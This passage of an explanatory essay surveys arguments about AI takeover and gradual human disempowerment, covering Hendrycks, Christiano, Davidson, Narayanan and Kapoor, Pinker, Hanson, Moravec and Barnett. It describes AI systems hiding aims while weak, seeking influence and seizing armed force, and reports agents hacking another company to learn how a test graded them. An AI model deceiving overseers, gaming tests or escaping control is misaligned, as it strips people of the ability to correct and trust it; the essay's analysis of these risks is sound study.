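People do sometimes strike such bargains. Factories that employed children could undercut those that didn't, until governments banned the practice for everybody. The competition argument is more convincing about rival states than about rival insurers, because a government can impose limits on all the firms in its territory but no one can impose them on all governments. Kulveit and colleagues concede that limits on AI would work much less well if only some countries adopted them, and that the strongest economies might then be the ones whose people had the least influence.

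### Does natural selection apply to AI?

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, gives the competition argument a biological form in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). Natural selection doesn't require genes or even living things. Following the biologist Richard Lewontin, Hendrycks lists three conditions:

- **Variation:** the members of a population differ from one another.
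- **Retention:** later members resemble the earlier ones they derive from.
- **Differential fitness:** some variants leave more copies or descendants than others because of how they differ.

Wherever these conditions hold, traits that help a variant spread become more common, whether or not anyone likes them. Hendrycks expects the traits that spread among AI systems to include deception and the pursuit of power. He calls such systems selfish, meaning that they promote their own spread at others' expense, and thinks this could lead to human extinction.

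A small advantage can be enough for one kind of AI agent to outnumber the rest after many rounds of copying. Suppose 1% of agents act without waiting for a person's approval, and in each round users make 10% more copies of these agents than of the others. The ratio of agents that don't wait to agents that do starts at 1 to 99 and grows by a factor of 1.1 each round, so the agents that don't wait become the majority after about 48 rounds, or four years if a round takes a month. A small intervention might prevent this, since a tax or rule that cut the copying of those agents by 10% would more than cancel their advantage.

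AI systems meet the three conditions, at least loosely. Companies offer many models and customers adapt them, although much of the variety comes from a few underlying models. Developers reuse code and data from one generation to the next, and they drop models that sell badly.

Traits can persist even when nobody means to keep them. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, the press wrote about it, and this text ended up in the training data of later models. A few lines of instructions could then make another company's model behave similarly. But the example also counts against Hendrycks's argument, because companies now usually adjust their models to keep Sydney from reappearing.

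People still do most of the selecting among AI systems, and they select the ones they like. Generations of breeding made dogs friendlier to humans than the wolves they descend from. If people keep choosing which AI systems to copy, the most likely result is systems that please them, which could mean flattery more often than aggression. Hendrycks' conclusion requires either that pressure from rivals overrides what people would otherwise choose or that machines do the choosing. It therefore depends on the competition argument and isn't separate evidence for it.

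### Comfort or extinction

The process could stop at a point where people are safe and well fed but unable to change anything important. Some people building AI would settle for this. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) quotes an employee of a leading AI company who sees no alternative to permanent rule by an AI, which he hopes will be benevolent. He doesn't prefer this future, but he thinks it is much better than everybody dying. After three weeks in San Francisco, Teslo had found that many people there held similar views.

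Sienicki and Sienicki point out that disempowerment is permanent only if people lose both their influence and every realistic way of getting it back. People often delegate decisions while keeping the power to change the rules or dismiss the decision-makers. Christiano explained on the podcast AXRP (2021) how they might lose that power. Once people have delegated the world's work to something like 100 billion AI "employees", those systems could stop anyone from undoing the change, and nearly everyone doing anything in the world, counting the AIs, would be against undoing it.

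Extinction requires more than obsolescence. The machine economy has to be able to run without any people, including the ones who mine its metals and repair its power stations. It also has to take or spoil something that people can't live without. And everyone who could prevent this, human or machine, has to let it happen. Feeding eight billion people takes a large share of the world's fertile land, so competition for land and energy could plausibly kill a great many of them. Keeping a few million alive would take far less land, so even mass death wouldn't necessarily lead to extinction.

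Kulveit and colleagues say only that extinction is plausible, but they quote Critch's 2024 estimate of a 50% chance that humanity gradually cedes control to AI and dies out as a result, through pollution, exhausted resources, war or a mix of these. Critch thought the process would most likely start in the 2030s, with the last people dying in the 2040s. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, also doubts that people would survive for long after handing over power, even if every AI did what its user wanted.

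A slow loss of control could also end in an attack. In the second half of *What failure looks like*, Christiano suggests that training may produce some systems that seek influence for themselves and behave well only as long as that is the best way to gain more. A war or a cyberattack might then cause so many automated systems to fail at once that people couldn't recover. The influence-seeking systems would no longer have a reason to cooperate, and might not carry out generals' orders.

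The researcher Carl Shulman complained in the comments on *What failure looks like* that readers were missing that the story ends with AI systems in control of the world's armed force. Christiano agreed that machines would take over by force soon after things went wrong, perhaps within about a year, though he said he expected people to solve the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe. So his story is partly an account of how people might become weak enough for a takeover to succeed, and it fits MIRI's fears better than its slow beginning suggests.

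### Would people with honest assistants let it happen?

Tom Davidson, who has studied how a small group might use AI to seize power, makes the main objection in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (Davidson, 2025). If alignment works, anyone who wants a truthful and extremely capable adviser can have one. The presidents of the United States and China and the heads of the main AI companies would certainly want one. It would warn them that they were about to lose control, and they are few enough to reach a deal. They would also interact repeatedly, which makes cooperation easier because each can punish the others for cheating.

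Davidson accepts that most people could lose their influence as the economy stops needing them, but he doesn't see why the people at the top would lose theirs. He therefore expects extreme concentration of power in human hands, and guesses that this, or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI, is about ten times as likely as aligned AI disempowering everyone. He adds that if the problem is gradual, people will have time to study it and respond, with AI's help.

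Kulveit replied below the essay that Davidson is wrong about who is in charge, because the head of a large institution often serves it more than they control it. A government's AI systems would be aligned with the government as an institution, and its officials could end up approving whatever the systems proposed. Systems that obeyed the president personally would turn a republic into a dictatorship, which both the state and its citizens would resist. Kulveit's example is Britain's tax authority, His Majesty's Revenue and Customs. Medieval kings had real influence over what their customs officers collected and could spend the money. The present king has neither power, though the agency still bears his title.

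His co-author David Duvenaud used the same comparison in an interview with Robert Wiblin. England's landowners had land and political connections when the Industrial Revolution began, but still missed out on most of the new wealth. But as another commenter pointed out to Kulveit, English kings noticed they were losing power. Parliament's supporters beheaded Charles I and later drove out James II. The history of the monarchy shows that a title can outlast the power behind it, and that rulers who see their power going tend to fight for it.

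Kulveit's stronger point is that people may not want to hear the warning. Duvenaud expects them to know their AI is biased but trust it anyway, as they do Wikipedia, because most people have nothing better. Davidson tried to build the best version of this case, in which companies sell assistants that flatter their users, and people take warnings as attacks on their way of life. Rival countries can't make a deal because neither will let the other's AI inspect its systems closely enough to establish trust. Davidson found this scenario more convincing than he had expected, but still not very likely. An AI has to be truthful where people can check it, and it may then be truthful elsewhere too.

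The remaining disagreement is about what *aligned* means. An assistant that does what its user asks may help him avoid an unpleasant subject, while one that looks after his long-term interests would bring it up. Davidson's objection works if leaders have the second kind, but nobody yet knows whether companies will build it or leaders will choose it.

### Would people put up with it?

Ordinary people might also resist. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues include only the feedback that makes matters worse, so in their account society slides towards disaster with little resistance. He thinks history makes this unlikely. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers broke threshing machines in the 1830s. More recently, Hollywood's writers went on strike and demanded rules on the use of AI. The people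 whose jobs AI threatens are often skilled professionals, who may organise better than the textile workers did.

Jedlička admits that the machine-breakers had little lasting effect. Their employers still needed workers afterwards, which gave later unions something to bargain with. Kulveit and colleagues argue that a state with advanced AI could predict unrest and shut it down before it mattered. If so, resistance would have to come early, while employers still need workers and soldiers can still refuse to fire.

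A political response may not come early. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) argues that governments tend to deal with visible crises, so they rescue an industry that collapses but neglect the slower loss of people's role in the economy. A struggle might also end badly. Jedlička imagines a bloc of people whose living depends on AI opposing a movement of those it has pushed aside, and he thinks serious conflict is possible long before machines are in charge.

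His other objection is stronger. Kulveit and colleagues describe a global and permanent loss of influence, but AI is spreading under very different institutions. The European Union regulates more strictly than the United States and has stronger protection for workers, while the Chinese Communist Party tightly controls companies and what the public hears. Jedlička therefore expects the outcome to differ from country to country.

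Davidson largely accepts that most people could lose influence once institutions stop needing them, and neither critic refutes it. Their objections weaken the stronger claim that everyone, everywhere, would lose influence permanently. If even one large country kept its people in charge, others could copy it. For the stronger claim to hold, that country would have to fall so far behind its rivals that it gave in or could no longer defend itself.

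## The case that AI stays a technology under human control

In both the extinction and gradual disempowerment scenarios, very capable machines end up with power over people. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University think people can prevent this. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, they treat AI as a tool and argue that keeping control of it requires neither drastic policies nor technical breakthroughs.

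"AI as Normal Technology" counts even electricity and the internet as normal technologies, and predicts that AI will change society about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. The paper uses the phrase to describe present AI, to predict its foreseeable future and to recommend how to treat it. The prediction doesn't extend very far ahead. According to the paper, someone living at the start of the Industrial Revolution could have planned usefully for a world of factories but could not have predicted computers.

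### From the laboratory to the workplace

The essay separates invention, innovation and adoption. *Invention* produces new methods, such as large language models, the text-trained networks behind today's chatbots. *Innovation* turns those methods into products, and *adoption* is the decision to use them. Narayanan and Kapoor later split adoption in two, because individuals can learn to use a product long before organisations and laws change to suit it. They stress in a guide to the thesis in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that AI helps or harms people only once somebody deploys it. Companies, customers and regulators therefore get many chances to change the outcome after a method is invented.

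Their main historical example is the electric factory. In early factories, one large steam engine drove all the machines through belts and gears. Owners who simply replaced the engine with an electric generator gained little. The gains came some 40 years later, after owners had rearranged their buildings around the assembly line and changed how they trained and hired people. Narayanan told this story in a July keynote to machine learning researchers, published as *What will be left for us to work on?* (AI as Normal Technology, 2026). He thinks the same kind of reorganisation will take decades for AI and has hardly begun even in software.

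Software also shows why a large improvement in one task may do little for the whole job. Narayanan estimates that writing and debugging code was only about a third of a software engineer's work. If AI did that third instantly and nothing else changed, engineers would finish projects 1.5 times as fast, because they would still have to find out what customers need and take responsibility for the result.

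Another limit is reliability. An agent that succeeds 70% of the time might always succeed at the same 70% of tasks, so a company can safely give it those. Or it might fail unpredictably at any task 30% of the time, which makes it useless for most work that nobody checks. Standard tests give both agents the same score. Narayanan's team measured reliability separately in models that three leading companies had released over about two years, and found that accuracy had risen sharply but reliability had risen by only five or ten percentage points.

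Where mistakes could do serious harm, caution slows adoption further. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay draws on a survey of about 50 uses of software to predict what individuals will do, such as whether someone will commit a crime. Most still relied on decades-old statistical methods. One tool for detecting sepsis looked accurate in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases when used in hospitals.

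### Is AI spreading slowly?

The best-known reply comes from the AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems rapidly improve themselves and, in one ending, kill everyone. The group's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* argues that Narayanan and Kapoor looked at the most careful users, although the most aggressive ones set the pace of adoption. A hospital may spend months deciding whether to buy a sepsis detector, but a doctor can ask a chatbot about a treatment plan without telling anyone.

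The two sides also disagree about how much people use AI now. The AI Futures Project cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an American Medical Association survey in which about 12% of doctors in 2024 asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11% the year before. Many more used AI for tasks like transcribing notes. By August 2024, 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but it took up between 0.5% and 3.5% of working hours. Narayanan and Kapoor think the hours matter more than the number of users. The AI Futures Project replies that an official could get a country's tariff policy from a chatbot in a single session.

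Both can be right about the economy as a whole, where AI use is wide but mostly shallow. The dispute over extinction depends more on a few users. The AI Futures Project names AI companies, governments and the armed forces. AI companies are good at using AI and face little regulation, so the slow electrification of factories is a poor guide to how quickly they will use one AI system to build the next.

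In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in May 2026, Narayanan and Kapoor make the related concession that criminals and terrorists can do harm without waiting for organisations to adopt AI. The same would apply to an AI system acting against its operators. Slow adoption is therefore a good reason to doubt forecasts of sudden mass unemployment, but a much weaker reason to doubt forecasts of an AI takeover.

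### Would self-improvement remove the limits?

In 2025, the AI Futures Project expected AI to start improving itself within two to ten years, and to become so capable that most claims about what it can't do would no longer matter. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that the important limits are outside the AI system. Testing a new medicine often requires thousands of patients and takes 10 to 15 years, and an AI system can't shorten that by rewriting its own code.

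They make the same argument about self-driving cars, saying that development took over two decades because each round of learning on real roads had to be safe. The AI Futures Project responds that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, and that some are passable after ten or twenty hours. It argues that cars took so long because the software needed far more experience than a person does, and that future systems may need less.

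The example of the teenager is a good answer about driving and a poor one about medicine, because a side effect that takes five years to appear will take five years no matter who is watching for it. But an AI system that wanted power might not need to pass a clinical trial. Many of the limits that Narayanan and Kapoor describe apply to people who want to do something useful, openly and with permission. Theft and sabotage face other obstacles, such as security and the police, and the speed at which hospitals buy software is little evidence of how strong those obstacles are.

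Narayanan and Kapoor also expect AI's role in AI research to grow gradually, without a single moment when everything changes. The AI Futures Project doesn't predict such a moment either, but it expects a steep rise, which it compares to the face of Mount Everest.

In a footnote to their guide, Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement. In his keynote, Narayanan likewise defends the framework "unless and until" there is such a break with the past. The framework is therefore least useful for assessing recursive self-improvement, which is MIRI's greatest worry.

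### Capability and power

The original essay says that people who fear superintelligence should be measuring power, meaning the ability to change one's environment. Humans have gained most of their power through learning and tools, with little change in their biology. In the keynote, Narayanan says that people today would seem superintelligent to a visitor from the ancient past. AI is another tool, so better AI also makes its users more capable. He concludes that the right comparison is between AI working alone and people using AI, and he thinks the people can stay ahead.

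How far AI can outdo people depends on how much room there is for improvement. Narayanan, in *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides for the World Bank, distinguishes tasks by what limits human performance. In chess the limit is the amount of calculation, so a computer wins easily. In medical research it is missing knowledge, which someone has to collect. Other tasks have a limit that neither people nor AI can pass. No intelligence could predict the weather precisely a year ahead, for example, because tiny differences in today's conditions grow into large ones. Narayanan thinks surprisingly many tasks have this kind of limit and that people are already close to it.

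The AI Futures Project makes fun of the related claim that superintelligence is too vague an idea to be useful. It borrows a joke from a 2017 paper by Garfinkel and colleagues, which uses similar reasoning to "prove" that no machine could ever be larger than a human. Whether a snake 40 feet long and six inches wide is larger than a person depends on how you measure, but a jumbo jet is larger on any sensible definition. Similarly, Mozart was certainly cleverer than a tree shrew, even though nobody can say whether he was cleverer than Einstein.

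The joke is a good reply to the charge of vagueness, but not to the point about power. A system could be far more intelligent than people and gain little from it if most of its tasks left little room for improvement or required resources that people controlled. But calling AI a tool doesn't guarantee that people will keep improving its results. A grandmaster who overrules a modern chess program usually makes the move worse. If other work comes to resemble chess in this respect, people with AI would have an advantage over AI alone only where a rule required their involvement.

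### Control without alignment

Narayanan and Kapoor say in their guide that people can control AI without solving alignment, and that this "doesn't even seem particularly hard". They say a company can do it with ordinary engineering, by giving a system access only to what it needs for the job, monitoring and auditing its actions, and installing a circuit breaker that cuts it off when something goes wrong. Narayanan compares the office worker of the future to a crane operator. The machine does the heavy lifting and the person decides what to lift, so more and more of the job is controlling the machine.

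While MIRI looks for safety in the system's goals, Narayanan and Kapoor look for it in the system's surroundings, where improvements in the AI's design can't remove it. The strength of those surroundings is already in question. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) describes how hundreds of OpenAI's agents got onto the internet and hacked another company to find out how a test was grading them. Better security might have stopped them, but if one of the most expert companies in the world failed to provide it, control is harder than the guide suggested.

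A company might also decide to hand over control. Some thought experiments imagine AI systems that own companies and hire and fire people. Narayanan responds that such a world would already be a catastrophe for human dignity and democracy, even if every system were aligned. He objects to treating it as inevitable and then hoping that alignment will make it safe. He largely agrees with Kulveit and colleagues about what would be bad, but disagrees with them about whether people can refuse it. He says refusing will be hard and will take policy and politics. His optimism about control is therefore partly a recommendation, and competition between firms and between states might stop people from following it.

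Narayanan and Kapoor accept serious risks short of a takeover. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they expect AI to help some attackers and put poorly defended hospitals, schools and power grids in danger. They would rather strengthen the defences than restrict the models. For instance, governments can pay people to find and fix software flaws, or screen orders for materials that could go into a biological weapon. They argue that restrictions on the leading companies would help for only a few months, because freely downloadable models soon catch up.

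They call this approach *resilience* and say it needs only the normal process of making policy. But they also say the United States is bad at that process, because so many agencies and officials can block a decision and so many have to cooperate. Their plan depends on competent government, so their own doubts about the government make it less reassuring.

### Pinker and Alexander

Steven Pinker, a psychologist at Harvard, agrees that people exaggerate what intelligence can do, but he bases his argument more on the nature of minds than on the history of technology. In September 2026, Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger who helped write *AI 2027*, challenged him to a public debate. Pinker (2026) declined in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, saying that such debates reward clever put-downs. He apologised for any offence but stood by his view that most stories of AI doom are preposterous,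 such as the one about a machine that turns human bodies into paperclips.

Pinker thinks stories of AI escaping human control rest on a mistaken idea of intelligence as a single quantity that rises from animals through dull and clever people to a machine that knows everything. In his view, any intelligent system is a mechanism that is good at some problems and bad at others. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander (2026) replied that his argument doesn't depend on that idea. He argues that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the everyday sense, that later models will be more intelligent still, and that at some point they will pass humans. He grants that progress will level off eventually but sees no reason why it should do so just below the human level.

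Alexander adds that the separate mechanisms seem to improve together. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and researchers have found similar patterns in rats, primates and birds. Across generations of AI, the models that translate best also tend to write the best sonnets and make the best political forecasts, often without special training in these skills. This might be only because companies made each new model bigger and better in every way at once, so it doesn't prove that intelligence is one thing. But Alexander's argument depends only on AI models improving across many skills, and he has good evidence that they do.

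Pinker's past predictions also count against him. In a 2022 debate, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus had pointed out that GPT-3 couldn't work out how many trophies were on a table after someone added one to two others. Alexander said larger models would overcome such failures, and Pinker guessed they wouldn't. GPT-4 could do the sum. In 2023, Pinker noted that current systems couldn't tell that someone alive in the morning and the evening was alive in the afternoon, and he doubted they would improve exponentially. By the time of Alexander's letter, an OpenAI model had solved the Navier-Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations that describe how liquids and gases flow.

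Pinker's second argument has held up better. He writes that a system, however clever, can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. The clinical trial example illustrates the same limit, which is a good objection to stories in which a machine deduces everything it needs in an afternoon. It is a weaker objection to Alexander, who says his argument needs only a system that is more intelligent than people. People also have to observe and experiment, and some learn much more than others from the same evidence.

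The third argument is about motives. In his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*, Pinker wrote that intelligence is the ability to find means to an end, and that it does not include a wish to dominate. In his view, people associate the two because both evolved in humans. This is very close to the orthogonality thesis, so Bostrom and Yudkowsky agree with it, but they expect instrumental convergence to make a system seek power anyway.

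The AI in *AI 2027* kills people without hating them or wanting to rule. In the passage that opens Pinker's (2026) essay *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, it covers the prairies with factories and solar panels, finds the remaining humans in its way and kills them with biological weapons. Pinker's point is a good objection to films about resentful robots, but to answer this scenario he would have to show that real systems won't pursue their goals so single-mindedly. Amodei at least tries to show that with his argument about humanlike characters.

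Pinker does not dismiss all the dangers. The summary at the top of his September letter calls them real and suggests that talk of doom may be counterproductive. His November essay aims to distinguish AI safety from AI doom.

### Doubts about today's methods

Other sceptics think AI companies are taking the wrong approach. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, Newport (2026) writes that nobody knows how to build a superintelligence, or whether one is possible, and that making language models bigger won't be nearly enough. He thinks companies invoke recursive self-improvement to avoid saying how they would build one. He also thinks the attempt could cause harm even if it fails.

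Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, has long argued that language models can't reach human-level intelligence because they learn from text and lack a good model of the physical world. Like Pinker, he thinks the drive to dominate is a product of evolution and engineers needn't build it into machines. He accepts that people can use AI to harm one another and that it will disrupt many jobs. He thinks machines will one day surpass people through a different method, which he is trying to develop, so his criticism of language models bears more on when the danger would arise than on whether it would.

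When the idea that AI will kill all humans by 2030 reached television news in September, Marcus rejected it. But in 2023 he signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. For years his main worry has been that companies and governments will rely on systems that make things up, and that others will use them to spread falsehoods, which can do a lot of harm even if the systems aren't superintelligent.

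Objections to a particular method go out of date. Newport is right that no one can write down a design for a superintelligence, but nobody could write down a design for today's systems either, and training produced them anyway. The lack of a theory is a reason to be unsure about what comes next, so it doesn't justify confident denial or prediction.

### How the predictions have done

The economic half of the normal technology thesis has held up well so far. The journalist Derek Thompson, who rejects the half about safety, agreed in 2026 that the American economy looked much as it would with any other general-purpose technology. According to a Knight First Amendment Institute essay replying to him, he pointed to average growth, unemployment below 5% and rising employment even in jobs that had seemed easy to automate. Radiology is the standard example of such a job. Geoffrey Hinton said in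 2016 that AI would obviously outperform radiologists within five years and that people should stop training them, but there are more radiologists now than there were then.

These figures are weak evidence against the AI Futures Project's forecast, which depends on what happens inside AI companies, governments and armies. The project has sometimes been too cautious about those institutions. In its scenario, the American military signs large contracts with the leading AI companies in late 2026, but the Defense Department signed $800 million worth in 2025.

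Narayanan's claims about what AI can't do have held up less well. In his July keynote, he said that language models seemed nowhere close to the flashes of insight behind great discoveries, except possibly in a few narrow fields such as the problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. That is hard to maintain after a year in which AI solved several of the most famous problems in mathematics. He can fairly reply that a computer can check a proof, and that he expected AI to do best where checking is easy. An August essay on his list, AI as Normal Technology's *At a glance*, reports early evidence from two case studies that agents can't yet do open-ended AI research.

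He and Kapoor also made two directly testable predictions. They said that AI would not do meaningfully better than trained people, especially teams with simple software, at forecasting events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Alexander's evidence that newer models forecast better than older ones doesn't settle the forecasting prediction, which compares AI with expert teams. The persuasion prediction covers only actions against people's own interests. An AI that beat professionals at raising money for charity would cast doubt on it without refuting it, since donors may be glad they gave.

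A 2021 forecast gives some support to both sides. In it, Daniel Kokotajlo, later an author of *AI 2027*, described what 2026 would look like. Narayanan and Kapoor call his predictions about the technology "eerily accurate", but say that his predictions about its effects on society mostly pointed in the wrong direction and that he conceded this. So the people who expected rapid progress have been better at predicting what AI would be able to do than how it would affect society. *AI 2027* makes both kinds of prediction. It named 2027 as the single most likely year for its events, though its authors' median dates were somewhat later.

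## The case that humans persist beside more capable machines

Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to stay in control because good tools will keep them ahead of machines working alone. The economist Robin Hanson expects machines to get far ahead of people, but thinks people could still live well. Few people today could fight off everyone who might want to rob them, but most are fairly safe because their stronger neighbours rely on the same laws. Hanson thinks such laws could also protect humans from machines.

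### Choosing a country to retire to

In *Prefer Law To Values*, a 2009 post on his blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson says he asked his law and economics students what sort of robots they would want in the future. Most wanted robots that were short, stupid, short-lived and easy to kill. At a workshop around the same time, two dozen experts were happier with capable robots, but mostly agreed that robots must have the right values. Hanson thought the experts had overlooked something more important.

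He asks readers to imagine having to emigrate. You would want a country where people paid for your skills, sold you good things cheaply and left your life and property alone. You wouldn't look for one full of sickly, stupid people, and you probably wouldn't compare surveys of national values either. If you were retiring, your skills would matter less, but you would still want low prices and protection from theft.

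Hanson thinks that while robots are not vastly more capable than people, people are like working emigrants. They should want law-abiding robots to be as capable as possible, because capable partners are more valuable. Once robots are vastly more capable, people are like retired emigrants, who have little to sell and mostly need the robots to respect their property. If the robots "use the same law to keep the peace among themselves" as they use with people, Hanson expects a long and prosperous future in which human savings buy a comfortable but not central place.

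The argument depends on machines and humans sharing a legal system. Machines that do business with each other need some way to enforce contracts and prevent theft. If they developed within a human economy, the easiest way is to use the existing courts and property registers, which also cover human owners. A special treaty to protect humans would be much weaker, because the machines could drop it without disturbing their dealings with one another.

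Hanson argued in his post that if robots get what they want mainly by trading for it, people needn't care much what it is. Even robots that wanted to turn everything into paperclips, as one commenter imagined, would have to buy the steel. The same commenter also objected that the law would need some effective way to stop anyone from centralising power. This objection is stronger, because an AI that could defeat everyone else combined would have no need for courts.

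Hanson's argument relies on others punishing robots that break the law, so the robots don't need to value the law for its own sake. Another commenter thought that anyone who could build robots to value obedience to the law could give them other good values too, but Hanson's argument doesn't require that ability. It therefore avoids the alignment problem, but only as long as no machine or alliance of machines is strong enough to defy the rest.

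### Why workers don't rob pensioners

In *Retiring Humans*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson describes a talk he gave to about 70 retired people. They understood the idea of the human species retiring, but many believed that only empathy stops younger people from killing retirees and taking their things. Hanson thinks there are economic reasons as well.

In *The Age of Em* (2016), the economist Robin Hanson describes a world dominated by "ems", which are software copies of particular human brains. He argues that because humans own everything when the em economy begins, they could as a group keep a lot of wealth in land, shares, bonds and patents while the ems do the work. Pensioners live in much the same way now, even though workers could easily overpower them. Bryan Caplan, a fellow economist, quotes the main passage in a critical review for Econlib (2016).

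Suppose a government cancelled all the shares belonging to people over 70. Investors aged 60 would wonder whether the limit would come down next and start moving their money somewhere safer. Lenders would worry about their loans. The people with the most property would have good reason to oppose the plan, even if they disliked pensioners.

Hanson adds that workers have many direct social ties to retired people and expect to retire themselves. He admits that the second reason doesn't carry over, because no em expects to become human. But ems would also retire once newer ones outcompeted them, and would then be vulnerable in similar ways. He concludes only that ems "may be reluctant" to rob or exterminate humans. Even that requires ems and humans to depend on closely connected legal, financial and political systems and to keep their social ties.

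An em (an emulated human brain) would remember having a human family. The AI systems that companies are now training have no such ties, so for them the argument has to rely almost entirely on shared institutions. A commenter on *Retiring Humans* pointed out how robots might get round those institutions. Any age limit for pensioners is arbitrary and could move, so people who robbed pensioners might fear being next. Robots are clearly distinct from humans, so they could coordinate to rob every human without any robot having that fear.

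I think this is the most damaging reply to Hanson.

The threat of humans' property being seized is limited because different owners' property is hard to separate in a modern economy. If human pension funds held a quarter of a company, seizing their stake could also hurt machines that had lent against it or insured it. This protects humans only while their wealth stays mixed with that of machines.

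Hanson also worries that people will draw a line between themselves and machines. In *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (Quillette, 2023), he places fear of AI in a long history of "othering", or marking out groups for suspicion and exclusion. His students had told him that if he became a robot, he should lose all human privileges. If lawmakers agreed, machines would never live under the shared law his argument depends on.

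Caplan's main objection is that ems might run so fast that they lived through millennia in one human year, which would let even a small risk per generation add up quickly. If each generation of ems had only a 0.5% chance of expropriating humanity, the chance that at least one of 100 generations did so would be 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰, or about 40%. Caplan thinks 100 generations could pass in a single human year. At that speed, keeping the total risk below 10% for 50 human years would require a risk of no more than about 1 in 50,000 per generation.

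The calculation treats the risk in each generation as independent of the past, whereas a legal system that has lasted for 99 generations may be sturdier than a new one. But Hanson's book similarly concedes that the protection of human property may last only as long as em civilisation stays stable, and that nobody can offer much assurance of that over tens of thousands of subjective years.

Caplan doesn't expect the massacre himself, because he thinks employers would copy only docile workers. He also objects to Hanson's description of humans as marginalised, writing that if foragers owned 90% of the industrial world's financial assets, they would be "fabulously wealthy and ultimately in charge". In a reply to a reader below the review, Hanson suggested considering how much control stockholders have over public firms today. If the comparison is fair, humans could own most of the economy without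 running it, which is close to what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment.

### Pensions from birth

Hans Moravec, the roboticist Joy quoted on robots pricing people out of existence, also had a plan to delay that outcome. *The Age of Robots* (Moravec, 1993) describes it in detail, and it also appears in his book *Robot: Mere Machine to Transcendent Mind* (1998).

Moravec starts from an economy in which robots do all the essential work. Firms no longer pay wages, so most people can't buy their products. In the extreme case, robots fill warehouses with goods that nobody can afford. Shareholders still collect dividends, but he expects everyone else to outvote them. Governments would tax the automated firms and distribute the money through the state pension system, gradually lowering the retirement age to birth.

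Moravec bases his controls on company law. A company can already own property and make contracts, but it has no right to life, and a court can dissolve it. Robot firms would have the same status. Only humans would vote, so humans would set the taxes.

Moravec would also build the law into the firms' software. One part, immensely capable, would work out the consequences of each possible plan. A much simpler part would decide which consequences were desirable, and lawmakers would require it to reject illegal ones. Moravec thought such firms would have "no desire to cheat". If one went wrong anyway, the built-in laws would require the other firms to cut off its supplies or stop it by force. Antitrust rules would split up any firm that grew too large.

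In Hanson's scenario, machines obey the law because they need it, whereas Moravec relies on engineers to make them want to obey. Moravec's plan therefore requires a solution to inner alignment, which MIRI says nobody has. Today's neural networks have no separate, simple part where a legislature could write the company code.

In an interview with Platt in *Superhumanism*, Moravec proposed police and antitrust rules to deal with rogue firms. Platt objected that these were just a second set of rules to fix a problem with the first, and that the system seemed unstable. "It is unstable," Moravec agreed, adding that everything would depend on how people created it.

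One weakness is that the firms could presumably persuade voters to cut the taxes that fund everyone's pension. The firms have to win human customers, and Moravec expects them to develop ever more accurate models of human psychology and to manipulate people "like adults redirecting toddlers". Those customers are also the voters who are supposed to protect the pensions.

Another weakness is that taxes and safety rules on Earth would push research into space. If a research station's parent company then went bankrupt, the station might keep running unsupervised and could gradually rewrite its built-in laws. Moravec expects such machines to outgrow those on Earth and eventually want the planet for themselves. "I don't think humanity will last long under these conditions," he told Platt.

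In *Preview of a new book by Hans Moravec*, Moravec writes that "tame" superintelligences could support people "for a while", but that the future belongs to wild ones. He doesn't regard this as a tragedy, since he thinks of robots as humanity's children. The pensions he describes were meant to make humanity's last years comfortable, so his work gives little support to the hope that humans will last. Caplan similarly complains that Hanson counts ems (emulated human minds) as people's descendants and says little about the lives of biological humans.

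### When trade is cheaper than war

The AI researcher Matthew Barnett agrees with MIRI that AI systems may have aims very different from human ones, and that weak systems would have reason to hide those aims. But he thinks one system, or a united group of them, is unlikely to then take over the world by force.

Barnett's first reason is that power is usually spread out. Wealth and military strength are distributed very unequally, but a single person, firm or country rarely holds more than 80% of the total. Competing companies train different AI systems and then adapt them in different ways. Even identical copies might have different interests if each cared about what happened to itself. He expects machines to get better at working together only gradually, so people would have time to notice a dangerous alliance.

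He also argues that an AI able to win a war might still prefer not to fight one. It could get rich legally and buy what it wanted, whereas war destroys useful things and the attacker might lose. If humans are weak, they are easy to beat, but there is also less to gain from beating them.

In a standard model of bargaining, an AI and humanity can both gain by avoiding war, even if the AI would probably win. Suppose both want resources worth 100, the AI has a 90% chance of winning, and each side would lose 5 by fighting. The AI can then expect 90 − 5 = 85 from a war, and humanity can expect 10 − 5 = 5. Both would do better with any peaceful split that gave the AI between 85 and 95. This is true even if the AI doesn't share human values.

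However, peace may not be worth much to the weaker side. If the AI's chance of winning rises to 99.9% and its losses from fighting fall to 0.1, it can expect 99.8 out of 100 from a war, so humans can get at most 0.2 from a deal. That share might still support humans comfortably if the total were vast, but it shrinks as the machines get stronger.

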